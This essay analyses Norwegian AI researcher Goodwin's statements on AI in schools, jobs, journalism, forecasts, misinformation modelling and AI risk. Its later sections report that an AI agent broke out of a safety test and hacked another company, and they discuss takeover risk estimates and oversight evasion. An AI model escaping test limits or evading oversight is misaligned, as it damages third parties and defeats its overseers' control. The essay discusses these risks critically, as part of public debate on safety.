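Digi.no reports that the government recommends taking AI out of schools, and links to its own news story, where the recommendation is for primary school. Goodwin is sceptical, pointing out that ordinary tools such as Google search and Word now contain AI. He asks where people are supposed to learn to use it if not at school.

The first part of this is convincing, because a school that wanted no AI at all would have to give up or restrict programs it has used for years. Marti and colleagues also note that AI has quickly become part of everyday life in many Norwegian schools, so the advice would mean removing something teachers and pupils already use. His question is weaker if the advice covers only primary school, because Norwegian children leave it at about 13 and could still learn to use AI in lower secondary school. To object to the delay, he would need to argue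 that younger children benefit from starting early, and he does not do so in the interview. The article does not give the government's reasons or respond to them.

Asser is more positive about slowing down now, but she wants critical thinking in the curriculum at the same time. She sees being able to think wisely and understand how the technology affects us as a form of preparedness. Her proposal addresses part of Goodwin's concern, because children can learn about AI without using it for their schoolwork. A teacher could show ten-year-olds a made-up answer from a chatbot and have them look up the right one in the library.

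## Jobs, misinformation and superintelligence

In his 2023 talk to the ODA network, Goodwin called AI a big new opportunity for the IT industry. He said programmers had suddenly got many tools that would help them "program faster and better", as Cegal quotes him. His example was the Space Invaders game that a journalist who could not code had made with GPT. The game is a good demonstration but weak evidence about programming as a job. Space Invaders dates from 1978, hobbyists have published many versions of its code, and nobody has to maintain the journalist's copy or connect it to other systems.

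The University of Agder's *Researchers predict 10 ways artificial intelligence will shape the coming years*, a 2024 write-up of a podcast with Goodwin and his colleague Per-Arne Andersen, quotes Goodwin's prediction that coding "will become a thing of the past". He expects people to instruct programs to write the code instead. He says "purchasing competence" will then matter more, because someone who orders an app from an algorithm has to understand what they want. The write-up also credits both researchers with the view that software development is among the jobs that will disappear within a few years.

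The part about writing code has held up well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That limit was about an hour in March 2025 and had risen to several hours by the end of the year. But a model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so a firm that uses one for them still needs someone who can judge the result.

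Goodwin's "purchasing competence" is a fair name for that skill. The forecast about the profession is harder to judge, because a company can still need people to check its code but employ fewer of them.

### Who gains from the work

Goodwin thinks people misunderstand work because they often tie their need for money to their need for meaning in life without good reason. He and Andersen expect fewer tasks for humans by 2029 but more meaningful jobs. They leave open whether the gains will go to workers or to owners of capital. Whether the change is good news arguably depends on the answer, because a translator who loses half her assignments still has to pay the rent.

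He also doubts that trade unions can do much about it. He recalls that typographers had strong unions in the 1980s, but that this stopped mattering when computers and printers arrived, and he expects the same in Hollywood. The comparison shows that a union can rarely save a task that a machine does well and cheaply. It is weaker evidence about whether unions can influence how employers introduce the machine. Hollywood's screenwriters had already won some influence over this in their 2023 contract, which bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

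Goodwin was still concerned about job losses in September 2026, when he told Rognsvåg they were among the problems society already has or soon will have.

Goodwin has responded more coolly to concerns about the people whose work goes into the models. In the University of Agder's *Er det mulig å bruke KI på en etisk måte?* (2026) ("Is it possible to use AI ethically?"), his colleague Asser compares using ChatGPT or Claude to buying blood diamonds, borrowing the comparison from the American researcher Joy Buolamwini. She is referring to poorly paid workers who sort through violent and traumatising content so that the models can avoid it, and to writers whose texts the companies used without asking. Goodwin called this "a drastic claim" (translated). The comparison is harsh, since armed groups used diamonds to finance wars, but his objection does not dispute her description of the working conditions.

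### Who controls the news

Goodwin's earliest openly available comment after ChatGPT's release is about journalism. It appears in *Can AI replace journalists and authors?*, a January 2023 University of Agder (UiA) article on the doctoral work of Rohan Kumar Yadav, whom Goodwin helped supervise. Goodwin says that the big technology companies are developing the models and "this means that they will control much of journalism". He says research at universities such as UiA would help ensure reliable tools.

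The worry was well founded, but the article also shows how hard it is to act on. Yadav had looked at data suggesting that AI could automate about 9% of an editor's job and 15% of a reporter's. He proposed doing this with a virtual assistant built on GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which both belong to OpenAI. A newsroom that adopted the assistant would have a Norwegian tool that depended on an American model, and OpenAI could still change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Yadav's research used both neural networks and the Tsetlin machine. A university can build and inspect a Tsetlin machine itself, but it can't use one to replace a model that writes articles.

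Yadav did not think AI would replace journalists any time soon. Two years later, his former supervisor, Goodwin, predicted that "what we know today as newspapers will largely not exist in five years." He was quoted in University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence will take over journalism within five years* (2025), a press release about a podcast with the doctoral student Jahn Thomas Fidje. He said AI would replace editors, journalists and analysts by making "hyper-personalized news" for each reader. The prediction is Goodwin's own, although the release presents most of the other predictions as joint work.

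The prediction runs until early 2030, so it may still come true, but the release doesn't explain where the facts would come from. A language model can turn a council meeting into a cheerful summary for one reader and an angry one for another, but somebody still has to attend the meeting, or get the minutes and notice that a figure is missing. If AI takes readers and advertising income from the newspapers that pay for this work, there will be less to personalise.

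### Five-year forecasts

Goodwin makes such predictions in podcasts, usually with a colleague and usually ten at a time. The table lists those about work, public life and the future of AI.

| Forecast | Made by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| People tell programs to write code instead of coding | Goodwin, 2024 | 2029 |
| AI-made films, music, books and games become the standard | Goodwin, 2024 | 2029 |
| Exams no longer exist | Goodwin, 2024 | 2029 |
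| No true general AI, but an unexpected breakthrough towards it | Goodwin, 2024 | 2029 |
| Newspapers largely disappear | Goodwin, 2025 | 2030 |
| AI has a formal role in politics | Goodwin and Fidje, 2025 | 2030 |

Goodwin made the prediction about exams, according to the 2024 write-up; the Norwegian headline credited it only to "researchers". "Why should we test something that artificial intelligence does better than us?" he asks. One answer is that exams are meant to find out what the student can do. Schools still test mental arithmetic, half a century after the pocket calculator. In 2026, a government committee was still proposing rules for who may grade Norwegian exams.

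The political forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2023 warning to the ODA network that language models do not know the truth. A few months after that warning, he suggested that politicians could use AI to decide on "everything from bike paths to new hospitals" instead of appointing committees and struggling with experts who disagree. But experts on hospitals often disagree because one gives more weight to travel time and another to specialist care. A model's answer would also depend on how those priorities are weighted, and voters may never learn what the weighting was.

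Neither write-up gives probabilities, and hardly any of the forecasts comes with an argument. The forecasts are best read as a professor thinking aloud for a general audience. The university's communication staff wrote the headlines, which make the forecasts sound firmer.

### False information and how it spreads

Most of what Goodwin says about false information concerns mistakes. In 2023 he warned about ChatGPT's made-up references, and an early 2025 instalment of the KI-skole, listed by UiA, dealt with how AI can fool people. No comparable warning from 2024 has turned up in openly available text.

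His 2025 forecast about newspapers describes a different danger. He says readers who want their news framed to the left or the right will get it, and AI will dominate the news with such bubbles. He adds that this is "of course" not positive. Looking up sources, the usual advice against hallucinations, does not help with this, because every story in a bubble can be accurate. One reader might hear only about crimes committed by immigrants, and another only about crimes against them. Jim Tørresen, a University of Oslo professor who examined Yadav's thesis, made the related point in 2023 that AI can make news more relevant and exciting to the reader while narrowing the range of knowledge and views.

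Goodwin's research on misinformation is older than ChatGPT and concerns how it spreads. University of Agder's publication list includes papers from 2021, 2022 and 2024 that he wrote with Ahmed Abouzeid, Ole-Christoffer Granmo and Christian Webersik. The 2021 paper combines two methods. One is the Hawkes process, a model of events that set off more events. In a common form, the rate at which user *i* posts at time *t* is

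λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Σₖ e^(−β(t − tⱼₖ))

Here μᵢ is how often user *i* posts unprompted, αᵢⱼ is how strongly user *j* influences user *i*, tⱼₖ is the time of *j*'s *k*th earlier post, and β sets how fast the influence fades. Suppose Kari shares one misleading post a day on her own, and each post from Ola at first adds 0.5 to her rate. Just after Ola posts twice in quick succession, Kari's rate is about two a day, and then it falls back towards one. The other method is the learning automaton, a very simple program that tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards what worked. Each user in the model has one, and together the automata divide a limited budget for encouraging people to share accurate posts. The Hawkes process estimates how much misinformation everyone would then see. The 2022 paper adds fairness, so that the budget does not reduce average exposure while leaving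 some users as exposed as before.

The method works the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the false post, which makes it more useful now than when the work began. But somebody must first decide which posts are false, and generative AI produces far more posts to check. The platforms would also have to let somebody influence what their users share, and they have little commercial reason to.

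### Losing some control

"AI works marvelously well, but we also lose some control over the technology," Goodwin said in 2023. Cegal prints this as a highlighted quotation without explanation, so Goodwin may have meant anything from unpredictable answers to something much more serious.

In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) reported on the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. No response to the letter from Goodwin has turned up. In November he joined Strümke, Häggström and Pettersen on a panel about the opportunities and risks of AI, which Vett og vitenskap published.

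His 2024 forecasts do include one concrete fear. He expected China, the United States and India to build increasingly advanced AI weapons, and imagined one country inventing "highly intelligent drone swarms" and others responding with something worse. The sales copy for his 2020 book had described autonomous weapons beyond human control as a fabrication. Drone swarms under human control are different, but he had clearly become more willing to talk about AI and mass destruction.

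By September 2026 the subject was front-page news. Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-topp dypt bekymret* ("AI chief deeply worried") describes an essay by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, use the time to make them safe, and let independent parties confirm that they had done so. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had broken out of a controlled environment during a safety test and hacked into the company Hugging Face.

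The broadcaster NRK asked Goodwin about this. *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* ("AI chiefs fear the development"; Kræmer and Rønning, 2026) first quotes Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who had compared AI agents to a hostile civilisation. Wig thinks the end of human civilisation is unlikely, but says that anyone told they had a 10% chance of getting cancer next year should take it seriously. He wants the state to regulate the companies.

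Goodwin agreed with much of what Wig said. He thought people exaggerated a little when they almost gave the agents human qualities. He said developers build the agents to work with other agents and to try to hack, so they succeed when someone sets them to hack, and that they can now do a good deal more than before.

This usefully corrects talk of civilisations, but it explains only why the agents are able to hack. It does not explain why the agent in the July test went outside the test's limits, which is what worried Amodei and Wig. The danger also does not depend on human qualities. Wig says the agents are only computer code but behave like systems that could threaten people. A program that goes through another company's servers to get a test score does the same damage whether or not it wants anything.

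Other Norwegian researchers disagreed about how seriously to take the warnings. In *Kan KI utslette oss?* ("Can AI wipe us out?"), Resvoll (2026) interviewed Michael Riegler of OsloMet, who does not believe AI will cause extinction and says the predictions rest on weak data. Kristian Wold, of the non-profit organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), would not rule it out. Granmo, who heads Goodwin's research centre, said the technology had become much more powerful but was still unreliable, so what matters is how many tasks people hand over to it. He sees a risk both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much, which is a good reason to hesitate before letting AI choose a hospital site. His view is perhaps the best available interpretation of Goodwin's 2023 remark.

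### "We are nowhere near that"

Twelve days after the NRK article, Goodwin explained to Rognsvåg why he disliked Trump's order to call AI "superintelligence". He defines general AI as AI that is as good as humans at everything humans can do. Superintelligence, by his definition, is better than humans at everything they master, including making new AI, so it could quickly lead to more and better AI. Today's AI, which he calls narrow, is neither. He said we may get general AI, and after that perhaps superintelligence.

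His own Space Invaders example already counted against "narrow", which fitted even less well by the time of the interview. According to Kræmer and Rønning, Anthropic reported that month that people were using its models for weapons development, surveillance and fraud.

Granmo's complaint that the technology is still unreliable counts against calling it general in Goodwin's sense. The models have broad but uneven abilities, and Goodwin's scale has no category for that. He requires general AI to match humans at everything, so a model that outdid every physicist but couldn't edit a video properly would not qualify.

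The same strictness makes his main claim easy to defend, since superintelligence by his definition did not exist in September 2026. The Norwegian Board of Technology's glossary, which Rognsvåg quotes in support, has a slightly looser definition that requires AI to surpass humans in "all or most" areas (translated). The difference could matter in a few years, since a model might meet the looser definition long before the stricter one.

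Goodwin objects to the new name because, in the worst case, it could lead us to try to solve the wrong problems. He argues that a superintelligent AI would create quite different problems for society from those we have now or will have soon, such as bias in the models, copyright, "AI slop" (the flood of poor AI-made content) and lost jobs. The argument assumes that a name affects which problems people focus on, which is plausible though hard to prove. An agency with money for one project on "superintelligence" may well choose to study runaway robots rather than a recruitment program that rejects women. But Goodwin's list leaves out agents that break out of their tests, which are a problem in 2026 even though they aren't superintelligent.

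Goodwin told Rognsvåg that AI is ChatGPT and image recognition on Instagram, while superintelligence is "robots taking over the world", and "we are nowhere near that" (both translated). But his own definition of superintelligence concerns ability and doesn't mention a takeover. An AI could surpass humans at everything and still follow instructions, and one that is very bad at half of what people do might still cause a disaster by hacking.

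Expert opinion partly supports him. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown to do so. However, the safety report predates the July break-out, and Axios also mentions recent agents that resemble the kind people fear.

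Others are far more worried. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training on human feedback, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% in his post *My views on "doom"* (2023). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning its models, estimates the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, according to Resvoll. Such figures are uncertain, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself said 10–20%, calls them wild guesses, as Axios reports. But they are forecasts about systems that companies may build in the coming years, so Goodwin's point that superintelligence does not exist today cannot refute them.

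The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Goodwin's view. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will affect society slowly, even when the models improve quickly, because people and organisations take time to change. They share his interest in existing problems. One of their central recommendations is to make society more resilient rather than wait.

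A reader could easily take Goodwin's "nowhere near" to mean that preparations can wait, though he never told Rognsvåg that. His definition suggests the opposite. If AI that makes better AI can speed up its own development, superintelligence may arrive soon after the first clear sign of it. Governments are slow by comparison. Norway's official report on AI in higher education came more than three years after students had started using ChatGPT. Some preparations would also be useful even if no AI ever tries to take over. Independent testing and strict limits on what agents can access, for example, would have helped Hugging Face in July.
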